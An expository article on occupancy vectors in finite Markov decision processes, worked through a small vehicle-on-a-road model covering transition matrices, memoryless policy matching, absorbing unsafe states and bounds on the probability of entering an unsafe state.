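# Occupancy vectors in finite Markov decision processes: reasoning about policies one timestep at a time

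## Finite Markov decision processes, paths and occupancy vectors

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly, where the outcome of each action depends partly on chance. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s and are now used in ecology, economics and telecommunications. They also underlie most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. An occupancy vector for an MDP lists the probability that the agent is in each possible state at a given time. It is useful for working out how likely an agent is to end up somewhere dangerous, because it replaces a very long list of possible histories with a short list of numbers.

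### The model, and a vehicle on a road

A finite MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities. The transition probability $P(s,a,s')$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For any one pair of $s$ and $a$, these numbers add up to 1. Time runs in whole steps, the timesteps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$

The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: the chances of the next state depend on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. That is a stronger assumption than it may look. If a vehicle's risk of skidding depended on how fast it was going one step ago, then "in the centre of the road" would be too coarse a state, and the modeller would have to split it into "centre, arrived slowly" and "centre, arrived fast". (Most textbooks also attach a reward or a cost to each step. A question about safety can do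 without one.)

The following model uses invented numbers and is small enough to check by hand. A vehicle is in the centre of the road, at its edge, or off it.

| State | Action | Next: centre | Next: edge | Next: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | slow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Centre | fast | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Edge | correct | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Edge | continue | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Off | (no choice) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

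The vehicle starts in the centre. The unsafe set $U$, the states the agent must not enter, contains only "off". As the last row shows, a vehicle that has left the road returns to the centre half the time, so being off the road is not permanent.

### Policies

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital et al., 2026) defines a policy as a sequence of decision rules, one for each timestep, that tell the agent what to do. A rule may depend only on the current state or on the whole history of states and actions so far, and it may specify a single action or give probabilities for several. A policy is stationary if it applies the same rule at every timestep. Papers on verification tend to call a policy a "strategy" or "scheduler", and papers on control call it a "controller".

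The cautious policy for the vehicle is to go slow in the centre and correct at the edge. It is stationary and deterministic. The example has only four such policies (two choices in the centre times two at the edge), but a vehicle that may change its rule from one timestep to the next has $4^n$ combinations of rules over $n$ steps. Policies with memory, such as "correct at the edge, unless you have already corrected twice", and randomised policies add many more. Randomising between actions averages the corresponding rows of the table, weighted by the probabilities of the actions. For example, a driver who goes slow in the centre with probability 0.8 and fast with probability 0.2 moves to centre, edge and off with probabilities 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01.

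### Paths, and the question about them

A path is one possible sequence of states from timestep 0 onwards. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, whose case study is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway by camera, give the probability of a finite path as a product with one factor per step:

$$\Pr(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} P(s_t, \pi(s_t), s_{t+1})$$

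Here $\pi(s_t)$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ picks in state $s_t$, and $s_0$ is the known starting state. If the starting state is random, we also multiply by its probability. If the policy randomises, each factor becomes an average over actions, as in the 0.86, 0.13, 0.01 row above. If the policy has memory, the action in each factor depends on the path up to that point.

Under the cautious policy, five paths of two steps have a probability above zero:

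| Path | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| centre, centre, centre | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| centre, centre, edge | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| centre, edge, centre | 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.06 |
| centre, edge, edge | 0.1 × 0.35 | 0.035 |
| centre, edge, off | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |

The safety question is how likely a policy is to enter an unsafe state within $n$ steps, which depends on whole paths. Given a list like this one, that probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that visit $U$ at any timestep from 0 to $n$. For the cautious policy and $n = 2$, only the last path does, so the sum is 0.005. Path safety requires this sum to stay below some limit over the horizon $n$, the number of steps the safety claim covers.

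In a stricter version, Scarbro and colleagues call a system safe when even the worst policy open to the agent meets the limit. In the example, the worst policy over two steps is to go fast in the centre and continue at the edge. The vehicle then leaves the road on the first step with probability 0.05, on the second step from the centre with probability 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, or on the second step from the edge with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The total is 0.135, 27 times the figure for the cautious policy. So the cautious policy meets a limit of 1% over two steps, but the system as a whole does not.

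There are too many paths to list. Even in this three-state model, the cautious policy has 5 possible paths after two steps, 12 after three and 4,410 after ten.

### The occupancy vector

The occupancy vector $d_t$ is the row vector whose entry $d_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at timestep $t$. In terms of paths, $d_t(s)$ is the total probability of all the paths that are in $s$ at that timestep, which is how Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *MDPs as Distribution Transformers*, define it (they call it the distribution at step $i$). Grouping the five paths above by their last state, with the entries in the order centre, edge, off, gives

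$$d_0 = (1,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad d_1 = (0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.87,\ 0.125,\ 0.005).$$

For instance, the 0.87 is 0.81 + 0.06. The entries are never negative and always add up to 1, and the probability of being in $U$ at timestep $t$ is the sum of $d_t(s)$ over the states in $U$. The definition applies to any policy, including one with memory. After ten steps, the vector summarizes 4,410 paths in three numbers. If a policy depends only on the current state, we can compute the vector without listing paths, because multiplying $d_t$ by a matrix gives $d_{t+1}$.

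The occupancy vector records where the agent is at timestep $t$ but not where it has been, which matters for safety. Under the fast-and-continue policy, the probability of leaving the road within two steps is 0.135, but the last entry of $d_2$ is only 0.11, because the path "centre, off, centre" (probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025) leaves the road and comes back. Reading the risk directly from $d_2$ therefore underestimates it. The standard fix is to make "off" an absorbing state, which the vehicle never leaves once it has entered.

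### Quantities that are easy to mistake for it

The worst confusion comes from reinforcement learning, where "occupancy" usually means a total or an average over timesteps. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, define a discounted version and a long-run version, both for pairs of a state and an action. With the actions left out, they are

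$$d_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, d_t(s), \qquad d_{\text{avg}}(s) = \lim_{H\to\infty}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} d_t(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later timesteps count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ in front makes the entries add up to 1. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu et al., 2024) also gives a version that averages over a finite number of steps. All of these mix many occupancy vectors into one. For the cautious policy, the discounted occupancy of "off" with $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 0.0094, and the long-run average is 1/76, or about 0.013. Neither number is enough to answer the safety question. The probability that a cautious vehicle has left the road at least once climbs towards 1 as the horizon grows, even though the vehicle spends only about 1.3% of its time off the road in the long run.

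A belief state is also a list of probabilities, one per state, but unlike an occupancy vector it depends on what somebody has observed so far. Suppose a control room learns that the cautious vehicle was at the edge at timestep 1. Its belief about timestep 2 is then (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), which puts ten times as much probability on "off" as $d_2$ does. If the control room had instead learned that the vehicle was in the centre, its belief would be (0.9, 0.1, 0). The edge report has probability 0.1 and the centre report has probability 0.9, and averaging the two beliefs with those weights gives exactly $d_2$. The occupancy vector is the forecast an analyst can make before the run starts. It doesn't imply that the agent is uncertain about its state, since the vehicle's policy depends on the state and the vehicle must therefore have access to its current state at every step.

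The literature doesn't always distinguish belief states from occupancy vectors. Akshay, Genest and Vyas (2018), in *Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes*, call the unconditioned vector a "belief distribution", although the strategies they study can observe the state. The name fits better in the related model they compare with, where the controller observes nothing, so there is nothing to condition on and the belief state equals the occupancy vector.

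A single run also has a record of visits, which gives the share of timesteps spent in each state. For a vehicle that goes centre, edge, centre, centre, the record is 75% centre and 25% edge. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, call such a record the empirical distribution, and its expected value over runs is an average of occupancy vectors. The record of any one run can differ greatly from that expectation. In an example from the 2024 paper by Santos and colleagues, the agent moves from its starting state to one of two others and stays there for ever. If a fair coin decides between the two and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted record of a run is either (0.1, 0.9, 0) or (0.1, 0, 0.9), while the expected occupancy is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), which no run produces. If the agent's score is the sum of the squares of the entries, every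 run scores 0.82, while the expected occupancy scores 0.415.

This gap doesn't arise for the probability of being in $U$, because that probability is a sum of entries, and for sums the average over runs equals the value at the average. The fraction of independent runs that are off the road at timestep 2 is therefore an unbiased estimate of $d_2(\text{off})$, but it can be a poor one. If the true value is 0.005, a tester who watches 100 cautious vehicles has about a 61% chance of seeing none of them off the road at that timestep.

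### Where the idea is used

In verification, which tries to prove that systems meet their specifications, most work on MDPs starts from paths. Tsai, Phalakarn and colleagues (2025), in *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, note that algorithms can compute the probability of reaching a given state in polynomial time, and that the programs PRISM and Storm do so efficiently for large models. A smaller line of work treats the MDP as transforming one occupancy vector into the next, and places requirements on these vectors.

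Reinforcement learning mostly uses the discounted version of the occupancy vector. The expected discounted cost of a policy is, up to a constant factor, the sum of its discounted occupancies weighted by the costs, so one can look for a good policy by searching for a good occupancy vector. Occupancy vectors can also express aims that a cost per step expresses badly, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible or imitating an expert's pattern of visits.

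Tsai and colleagues distinguish reading a probability as chance from reading it as mass, which is useful for large groups of vehicles. The 0.125 in $d_2$ is the chance that one vehicle is at the edge, but it can also be read as the share of the fleet there. Of 1,000 cautious vehicles that move independently, about 125 would be at the edge at timestep 2 and about 5 off the road. Bandyopadhyay, Chung and Hadaegh (2014) use the mass reading to steer swarms in *Probabilistic and Distributed Control of a Large-Scale Swarm of Autonomous Agents*. They divide space into bins and control the share of the swarm in each bin, and they tested the method in simulation and on real quadrotors. A safety rule for a swarm can then be a cap on crowding. In the swarm example of *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019), no bin may ever hold more than 30% of the expected distribution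 of agents.

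## How the vector changes from one timestep to the next

For the cautious vehicle, the vectors up to $d_2$ came from listing paths and grouping them by their last state. If a policy depends only on the current state, a shorter method is to write its transition probabilities as a matrix and repeatedly multiply the current vector by that matrix.

### The update rule

The transition matrix under a policy, $P_\pi$, has one row and one column for each state. Row $s$ holds the probabilities of the next state when the policy $\pi$ acts in $s$. For the cautious policy, this means copying the "slow", "correct" and "off" rows from the table of the model:

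$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.35 & 0.05 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update rule is then $d_{t+1} = d_t P_\pi$. It follows from the law of total probability. A vehicle that is in state $s'$ at timestep $t+1$ was in exactly one state at timestep $t$, so the probability of $s'$ is a sum over the possible previous states. Writing $S_t$ for the state at timestep $t$,

$$\Pr(S_{t+1}=s') = \sum_s \Pr(S_t=s)\,\Pr(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t=s) = \sum_s d_t(s)\,P_\pi(s,s').$$

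The second equality requires the Markov assumption and a policy whose action choices don't depend on earlier states or actions. The sum on the right is the entry for $s'$ in the product $d_t P_\pi$.

Multiplying $d_0 = (1, 0, 0)$ by the matrix picks out its first row, so $d_1 = (0.9, 0.1, 0)$. The next multiplication takes 0.9 of the first row plus 0.1 of the second, which gives $d_2 = (0.87, 0.125, 0.005)$, as before. For $d_3$ it helps to write out how much probability moves between each pair of states:

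| State at timestep 2 | Probability | To centre | To edge | To off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.87 | 0.783 | 0.087 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.04375 | 0.00625 |
| Off | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 1 | 0.8605 | 0.13075 | 0.00875 |

The bottom row is $d_3 = (0.8605, 0.13075, 0.00875)$. With repeated multiplication, the vector converges to (65/76, 10/76, 1/76), which further multiplication leaves unchanged. Its last entry is the previous section's long-run share of time off the road.

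### Policies that randomise or change with time

For a policy that randomises, each row of the matrix is an average over actions, like the (0.86, 0.13, 0.01) of the driver who sometimes goes fast in the centre. Akshay and colleagues and the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* give the same formula. With $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, it is

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

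If the policy changes with time, so does the matrix. Let $\pi_t$ be the rule for timestep $t$. Applying the update once per step gives

$$d_t = d_0\,P_{\pi_0} P_{\pi_1} \cdots P_{\pi_{t-1}},$$

which shortens to $d_0 P_\pi^{\,t}$ when the rule is always the same. The order of the matrices matters. Suppose the vehicle always corrects at the edge, and goes fast in the centre at only one of the first two timesteps. Going fast at timestep 0 gives $d_2 = (0.805, 0.1575, 0.0375)$, and going fast at timestep 1 gives $d_2 = (0.69, 0.26, 0.05)$. The early burst of speed leaves the vehicle a step in which to recover.

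### The cost, compared with listing paths

Each update takes one multiplication per nonzero entry of the matrix. The cautious policy's matrix has seven nonzero entries, so ten steps take at most 70 multiplications. Summing over paths instead would mean multiplying ten factors for each of 4,410 paths. The number of paths grows by a factor of about 2.32 per step, reaching about $4 \times 10^{36}$ at 100 steps, while updating the vector 100 times takes at most 700 multiplications.

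In general, with $m$ states, $n$ steps take at most $n m^2$ multiplications, and fewer if most transitions are impossible. The work no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the number of states can still be enormous. Twenty vehicles that react to one another, each with three possible positions, have $3^{20}$ joint states, or about 3.5 billion.

### Forwards with the vector, or backwards with a function

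Often the vector is only a means to one number, such as the probability of being off the road or an expected cost. Put the value of each state in a column vector $v$. The expected value one step from now is then

$$(d P_\pi)\,v = \sum_{s'} \Big(\sum_s d(s) P_\pi(s,s')\Big) v(s') = \sum_s d(s) \Big(\sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,v(s')\Big) = d\,(P_\pi v).$$

The two sides differ only in the order of a finite sum, but they describe different computations. The left side updates the probabilities by one step and then uses them to average the values, while the right side first computes $P_\pi v$, whose entry for state $s$ is the expected value one step later, starting from $s$. *Handout 5 for Markov Chains* computes such a column for three states with costs of 5, 1 and −2. From the first state, its chain moves to the first or the second with probability one half each, so the expected cost is 3. The other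 two states give 1/3 and 5 (the handout prints 1 instead of 1/3, because it writes −1 for the cost of −2 in that line). Multiplying the column (3, 1/3, 5) by the transition matrix again would give the expected costs two steps ahead.

For the cautious vehicle, let $v$ be 1 for "off" and 0 elsewhere. Then, written as rows to save space,

$$P_\pi v = (0,\ 0.05,\ 0.5), \qquad P_\pi^2 v = (0.005,\ 0.0425,\ 0.25), \qquad P_\pi^3 v = (0.00875,\ 0.030375,\ 0.1275).$$

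The first entries of the last two columns are the probabilities of being off the road at timesteps 2 and 3 from a start in the centre, and they match the off-road entries of $d_2$ and $d_3$. The backward pass also gives these probabilities for the other starting states. For instance, a vehicle that starts at the edge has a 4.25% chance of being off the road two steps later. The backward pass is therefore better suited to answering one question about many starts, while the forward pass is better for many questions about a single start. If the policy changes with time, the backward pass must apply the matrix for the last step first.

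Going backwards also lets an analyst choose the actions along the way. To find the highest possible probability of being off the road at timestep 2, the analyst starts from the same $v$ and takes the larger value over the actions at each state. One step back, that gives 0.05 for the centre (fast), 0.2 for the edge (continue) and 0.5 for off. Two steps back, slow in the centre gives 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065 and fast gives 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.11, so the worst case from the centre is 0.11. This is the last entry of $d_2$ under the fast-and-continue policy. A forward pass can't choose actions this way, because it reaches the first decision before it has any values for the states that follow.

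### Catching mistakes

Course notes titled *Markov chains* recommend checking that the current vector, every row of the matrix and the new vector each add up to 1. The third condition follows from the first two by the forward and backward identity. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then $P_\pi \mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$ because the rows add up to 1, so $(d P_\pi)\mathbf{1} = d\,(P_\pi \mathbf{1}) = d\,\mathbf{1} = 1$. The new vector also has no negative entries, because each entry is a sum of products of probabilities.

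A common mistake is to swap rows and columns, since textbooks use different layouts. In *Markov Chains*, column $j$ of the matrix holds the transition probabilities out of state $j$, and the matrix multiplies a column vector from the left. Either layout works if used consistently (the proof by Scarbro and colleagues, discussed later, contains a slip of this kind). If you swap the rows and columns of the cautious policy's matrix, the vector after one step is (0.9, 0.6, 0.5), which adds up to 2 instead of 1.

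The sum doesn't always reveal the swap. If a vehicle always moves from centre to edge, from edge to off and from off to centre, the columns of its matrix also add up to 1, and the swapped version runs the cycle in reverse. A safer test is to put all the probability in one state, multiply once, and check whether the result matches that state's row in the original table.

These checks don't catch a valid row in the wrong place. If somebody copies the "continue" row instead of the "correct" row, the second step gives (0.84, 0.14, 0.02). The entries add up to 1, but the probability of "off" is four times its true value. Comparing the result with a short list of paths will reveal the error, provided the path probabilities come from the original table, but running both passes on the same matrix won't, because both would use the wrong row.

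### Policies with memory

Consider a hurried vehicle that always corrects at the edge. In the centre it goes slow, unless it was at the edge one timestep ago, in which case it goes fast to make up time. For two steps its vectors equal those of the cautious vehicle, because it has had no occasion to go fast. At timestep 2, the probability of being in the centre is 0.87, of which 0.81 came from the centre and 0.06 from the edge. The 0.06 now moves by the "fast" row, and the result is

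$$d_3 = (0.8485,\ 0.13975,\ 0.01175).$$

The cautious vehicle has the same $d_2$ but a different $d_3$. So a matrix that depends only on this policy's action in the current state can't update the vector, because the policy has no single action for "centre".

What survives is a slightly more general rule. Let $A_t$ be the action at timestep $t$, and let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$ at that timestep. Then, for any policy at all,

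$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a)\,P(s,a,s').$$

The history may influence which action the agent takes, but under the Markov assumption, it has no further influence on the next state once the current state and action are fixed.

### Matching a policy with memory

This rule leads to a theorem that Derman and Strauch (1966) proved for a fixed starting state in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. For any policy $\pi$, however it uses the history, there is a policy $\pi'$ that depends only on the current state and the timestep and has the same $x_t(s,a)$ for every state, action and timestep. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy vectors. Derman and Strauch call a policy like $\pi'$ "memoryless", even though it can depend on the timestep.

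The matching policy copies the average behaviour of the original in each state at each timestep:

$$\pi'_t(a \mid s) = \Pr_\pi(A_t = a \mid S_t = s).$$

Where $d_t(s) = 0$, the right-hand side has no meaning and any choice will do, because the agent is never there at that timestep.

The proof is by induction over timesteps. At timestep 0 both policies have the same $d_0$, and $\pi'$ has the right action probabilities in each state by definition, so $x_0$ is the same for both. Now suppose that $x_t$ is the same for both. By the general rule, $d_{t+1}$ is a sum that involves only $x_t$ and the model's transition probabilities, so it is also the same for both. Multiplying $d_{t+1}(s)$ by the action probabilities $\pi'_{t+1}(a \mid s)$, which again agree by definition, gives the same $x_{t+1}$. The argument also works for a random starting state, as long as both policies start from the same $d_0$.

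For the hurried vehicle, the matching policy goes fast in the centre with probability 0 at timesteps 0 and 1. The probability rises to 0.06/0.87, or about 0.069, at timestep 2 and to 0.075/0.8485, or about 0.088, at timestep 3. So the matching policy has to change with time and randomise, even though the original rule does neither. Mansour (1999) gives essentially the same proof in *Markovian Policy*, and adds in the lecture notes *The Return Function* that deterministic policies would not be enough, since the randomness stands in for all the different histories that end in one state.

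The matching policy also depends on where the agent starts. If a hurried vehicle starts at the edge and is in the centre at timestep 1, it must have just come from the edge, so the matching policy goes fast there with probability 1. If the vehicle starts in the centre, the matching policy goes fast at that same state and timestep with probability 0. No single policy based only on state and timestep therefore matches the hurried vehicle from both starts.

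The result is now standard. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) cites it as Theorem 5.5.1 of Puterman's textbook on MDPs and extends it to agents that must commit to each action $m$ steps in advance. The matching policy in that setting depends on the state from $m$ steps ago and preserves the joint probability of that state and the current action.

The theorem narrows the search for a policy. The expected total cost over $n$ steps is a sum of the $x_t(s,a)$ weighted by costs, so no policy with memory can have a lower expected cost than every policy based only on state and timestep. Likewise, if a policy with memory meets a requirement on the occupancy vectors, so does some policy based only on state and timestep. Akshay and colleagues show that keeping the vector within limits can take infinite memory, but by the theorem that memory only needs to record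 the current timestep.

It is less useful for calculation. Finding $\pi'$ requires knowing how often the original policy takes each action in each state, which usually means computing with the original policy first. If that policy has finite memory, the usual method is to include the memory in the state. For the hurried vehicle, splitting "centre" into "centre, just back from the edge" and "centre, otherwise" is enough, and gives an ordinary four-state model with an ordinary matrix.

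### A coin toss at the start

A policy may need to remember only one coin toss. Suppose a fleet operator tosses a fair coin for each vehicle before it sets off, and gives it either the cautious policy or the fast-and-continue policy for the whole trip. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, show that a single rule can produce the same probabilities for the whole process without this initial randomisation. That rule may use the history, but by the theorem of Derman and Strauch, some rule that uses only the current state and timestep gives the same occupancy vector at each timestep.

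The tempting shortcut is to average the two matrices and use the average at every step. It gives the wrong answer:

| Method | Probability of being off at timestep 2 |
|---|---|
| One coin toss at the start | 0.0575 |
| A fresh coin toss at every timestep | 0.054375 |

The first figure, 0.0575, is the average of 0.005 and 0.11, the values under the two policies. It is higher because being at the edge at timestep 1 is evidence of how the coin landed. Fast-and-continue vehicles account for 5/7 of the probability there, so the matching policy continues at the edge with probability 5/7 instead of 1/2. In the centre at timestep 1, it goes fast with probability 7/16. With these two action probabilities, the update gives exactly 0.0575.

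### Discounted measures need less, and preserve less

A similar theorem holds for stationary policies, which don't depend on the timestep. It concerns the discounted number of visits to each pair of state and action, $\mu(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t x_t(s,a)$. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that for any policy there is a stationary policy with the same $\mu$. (They call only stationary policies "Markovian", whereas much of the older literature also uses the word for policies that depend on the timestep.) In a finite model with $\gamma < 1$, the stationary policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')$. In states that the agent never visits, the choice is again arbitrary, as Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*.

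This is a weaker kind of match, as an example from Laroche and colleagues shows. A single state has one action that stays and another that ends the run. The original policy stays a fixed number of times and then ends the run. Take two stays and $\gamma = 0.9$. The discounted visits to the state are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, of which 1.9 go with staying, so the stationary policy stays with probability 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70, at every timestep. Its discounted visits match the original policy's exactly, but its probabilities of still running at each timestep do not. At timestep 2, the original policy is still running with probability 1 and the stationary policy with probability 0.49. At timestep 3, the probabilities are 0 for the original and 0.34 for the stationary policy.

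A stationary policy with the same discounted occupancy as the original policy has the same expected discounted cost, but it may violate a limit on the risk at a given timestep that the original satisfies. The matching stationary policy generally changes with the discount factor $\gamma$.

### Whole paths need not match

Even the stronger match, timestep by timestep, leaves the probabilities of whole paths free to change. Two paths of the hurried vehicle show how:

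| Path | Hurried policy | Matching policy |
|---|---|---|
| centre, edge, centre, off | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| centre, centre, centre, off | 0 | 0.0028 |

The total is 0.003 in both columns, which is all that $d_3$ requires. The hurried vehicle only speeds up after it has been at the edge. The matching policy spreads the same amount of speeding over every vehicle in the centre at that timestep, so the second path becomes possible. Every path that is possible under the original policy is also possible under the matching policy, because the matching policy gives some probability to every action that the original ever takes at a given state and timestep.

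Two policies with identical occupancy vectors can therefore differ in quantities that depend on several timesteps jointly. One example is the probability of ever having entered an unsafe state. Another is the variance of the total reward, which depends on whether high rewards at one timestep tend to occur with high rewards at another. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies policies that trade off the expected total reward against its variance, and shows that deterministic policies based only on state and timestep are not enough for this problem. The optimal policy it constructs also uses the sum of the rewards received so far. If the state is enlarged to include this sum, the policy needs only the state and the timestep.

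## Turning a question about paths into a question about one timestep

A two-state example shows how much the risk can differ between policies with the same occupancy vectors. The agent starts in state A or state B, with probability 1/2 each. Under one policy, a fair coin decides the next state at every step. Under the other, the agent never moves. Both policies have the occupancy vector (1/2, 1/2) at every timestep.

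Now suppose B is unsafe, and consider the ten timesteps from 0 to 9. The first agent avoids B only if the random start and all nine coin tosses come up A, so it visits B with probability $1 - 2^{-10}$, or about 0.999. The second agent visits B only if it starts there, which has probability 1/2. No calculation based on these vectors alone can distinguish the two policies. We can fix this by changing the model before computing the vectors, so that an agent that has visited B still counts as unsafe at the final timestep.

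### Making the unsafe states absorbing

The new model has the same states and actions as the old one, and the same transitions out of every safe state. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever:

$$\tilde P(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } s \notin U,\\ 1 & \text{if } s \in U \text{ and } s' = s,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \in U \text{ and } s' \neq s. \end{cases}$$

Write $\tilde d_t$ for the occupancy vectors of the new model, and $\tilde d_t(U)$ for the sum of its entries over the unsafe states. Then for any policy and any number of steps $n$,

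$$\Pr(S_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le n) = \tilde d_n(U),$$

where the left side refers to the original model. Scarbro and colleagues prove this in two lemmas, as the first stage of their result about shielded agents.

The first lemma is that the change does not affect the probability of entering $U$ within $n$ steps. The probability of an $n$-step path that never enters $U$ is a product with one factor per step, and every factor belongs to a transition out of a safe state. Those transitions are the same in both models, so the path has the same probability in both. The probability of staying safe for $n$ steps is the sum over all such paths, so it is also the same in both models, and so is 1 minus that sum, which is the probability of entering $U$.

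The second lemma is that in the new model, this probability equals the mass on $U$ at timestep $n$. A path that enters $U$ by timestep $n$ can't leave, so it is still there at timestep $n$, and any path in $U$ at timestep $n$ must have entered it by then.

The proof of the first lemma has to use the safe paths because the probabilities of individual unsafe paths do change. Under the fast-and-continue policy, "centre, off, centre" and "centre, off, off" each have probability 0.025 in the original model. In the new model these probabilities become 0 and 0.05, so only their total stays the same. The argument also covers policies with memory, since a safe path gives the policy the same history in both models, and the policy's actions after the path enters $U$ no longer matter.

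In the coin example, half of the probability left in A now moves to B at each step, so $\tilde d_t(B) = 1 - 2^{-(t+1)}$ for the first policy, which is about 0.999 at timestep 9. For the second policy it stays at 1/2. For the cautious vehicle, the last row of the transition matrix changes from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0, 1), and three multiplications give

$$\tilde d_3 = (0.858,\ 0.13075,\ 0.01125).$$

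The probability of leaving the road at least once within three steps is therefore 0.01125.

If there are several unsafe states, each becomes its own trap, and its entry in the occupancy vector gives the probability that the agent reached that unsafe state first. An analyst who doesn't need this detail can merge the unsafe states into one, as *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) does.

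Making "off" absorbing also corrects the backward pass. In the original model, the highest possible probability of being off the road at timestep 2 was 0.11. Now the value of "off" is 1 at every timestep, so the last term of that calculation rises from 0.05 × 0.5 to 0.05 × 1. The total becomes 0.135, which matches the worst-case risk found by listing the paths.

An analyst also needs to consider only policies that use just the state and the timestep, because the matching theorem, applied to the new model, gives a policy of this kind with the same risk as any policy with memory. Matching in the original model can change the risk slightly. The hurried vehicle has a probability of 0.0249875 of leaving the road within four steps, and its match from the original model has 0.0249765. The difference arises because the matching policy copies the average behaviour of all vehicles in the centre at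 timestep 3. Some of them have already left the road and come back, and they make that average less risky.

### Three risk figures and their order

For the cautious vehicle over three steps there are now three candidate figures for the risk. The unmodified $d_3$ has 0.00875 on "off", the exact risk is 0.01125, and adding up the unmodified masses on "off" at timesteps 2 and 3 gives 0.005 + 0.00875 = 0.01375. These figures always come in this order. For any policy and any timestep $t \le n$,

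$$d_t(U) \;\le\; \tilde d_n(U) \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{n} d_k(U).$$

To see why, let $N$ be the number of timesteps from 0 to $n$ at which the agent is in $U$ in the original model. If the agent is in $U$ at timestep $t$, then $N \ge 1$, so $d_t(U)$ is at most $\Pr(N \ge 1)$, the exact risk. Since $N$ is at least 1 whenever the agent visits $U$ and 0 otherwise, its expected value, which is the sum on the right, is at least $\Pr(N \ge 1)$. This second inequality is Boole's inequality, or the union bound.

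The exact risk exceeds the final mass by the probability that the agent has been unsafe but is safe again at timestep $n$. In this example, that is the probability of the path "centre, edge, off, centre", which is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025. The sum exceeds the exact risk by the expected number of unsafe timesteps after the first one. This excess comes from the path "centre, edge, off, off", which also has probability 0.0025 because a vehicle off the road stays off half the time.

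Over longer horizons the three figures move far apart:

| Cautious policy | 3 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified mass on "off" at the last timestep | 0.00875 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Exact risk of ever leaving the road | 0.01125 | 0.118 | 0.486 |
| Sum of the unmodified masses | 0.01375 | 0.233 | 1.286 |

At 100 steps the sum is no longer a probability, but it is still the expected number of timesteps off the road.

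In general, the plain vectors can't narrow this range. In the coin example, they put the probability of visiting B between 1/2 and 1. The agent that never moves visits B with probability 1/2. An agent that switches state at every step has the same vectors, (1/2, 1/2) throughout, but it is certain to visit B within its first two timesteps.

Adding up the masses that the modified vectors place on $U$ overstates the risk, because a vehicle that has left the road once counts again at every later timestep. For the cautious vehicle, this gives 0.005 + 0.01125 = 0.01625, which is further from the exact risk than the unmodified sum. The exact risk is the sum of the probabilities of entering $U$ for the first time at each timestep. These are the amounts by which $\tilde d_t(U)$ grows, so the risk is 0.005 + 0.00625 = 0.01125.

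### Other questions about paths

Making a state absorbing works when a single visit decides the question. Many questions depend on more of the path, such as whether the vehicle was at the edge on two consecutive timesteps. For these, the analyst can add a memory component to the state. The memory takes one of finitely many values, starts at a value that depends only on the starting state, and changes by a fixed rule that looks at the old memory value and the new state. Such a rule is a finite automaton. With $\delta$ for the rule, the combined model has transitions

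$$P\big((s,m),a,(s',m')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } m' = \delta(m,s'),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The path so far determines the memory value, so each path of the original model corresponds to exactly one path of the combined model, with the same probability. If certain memory values mean that an event has happened, the probability that it happens within $n$ steps is the total probability of those values at timestep $n$. The policy may use the memory or ignore it.

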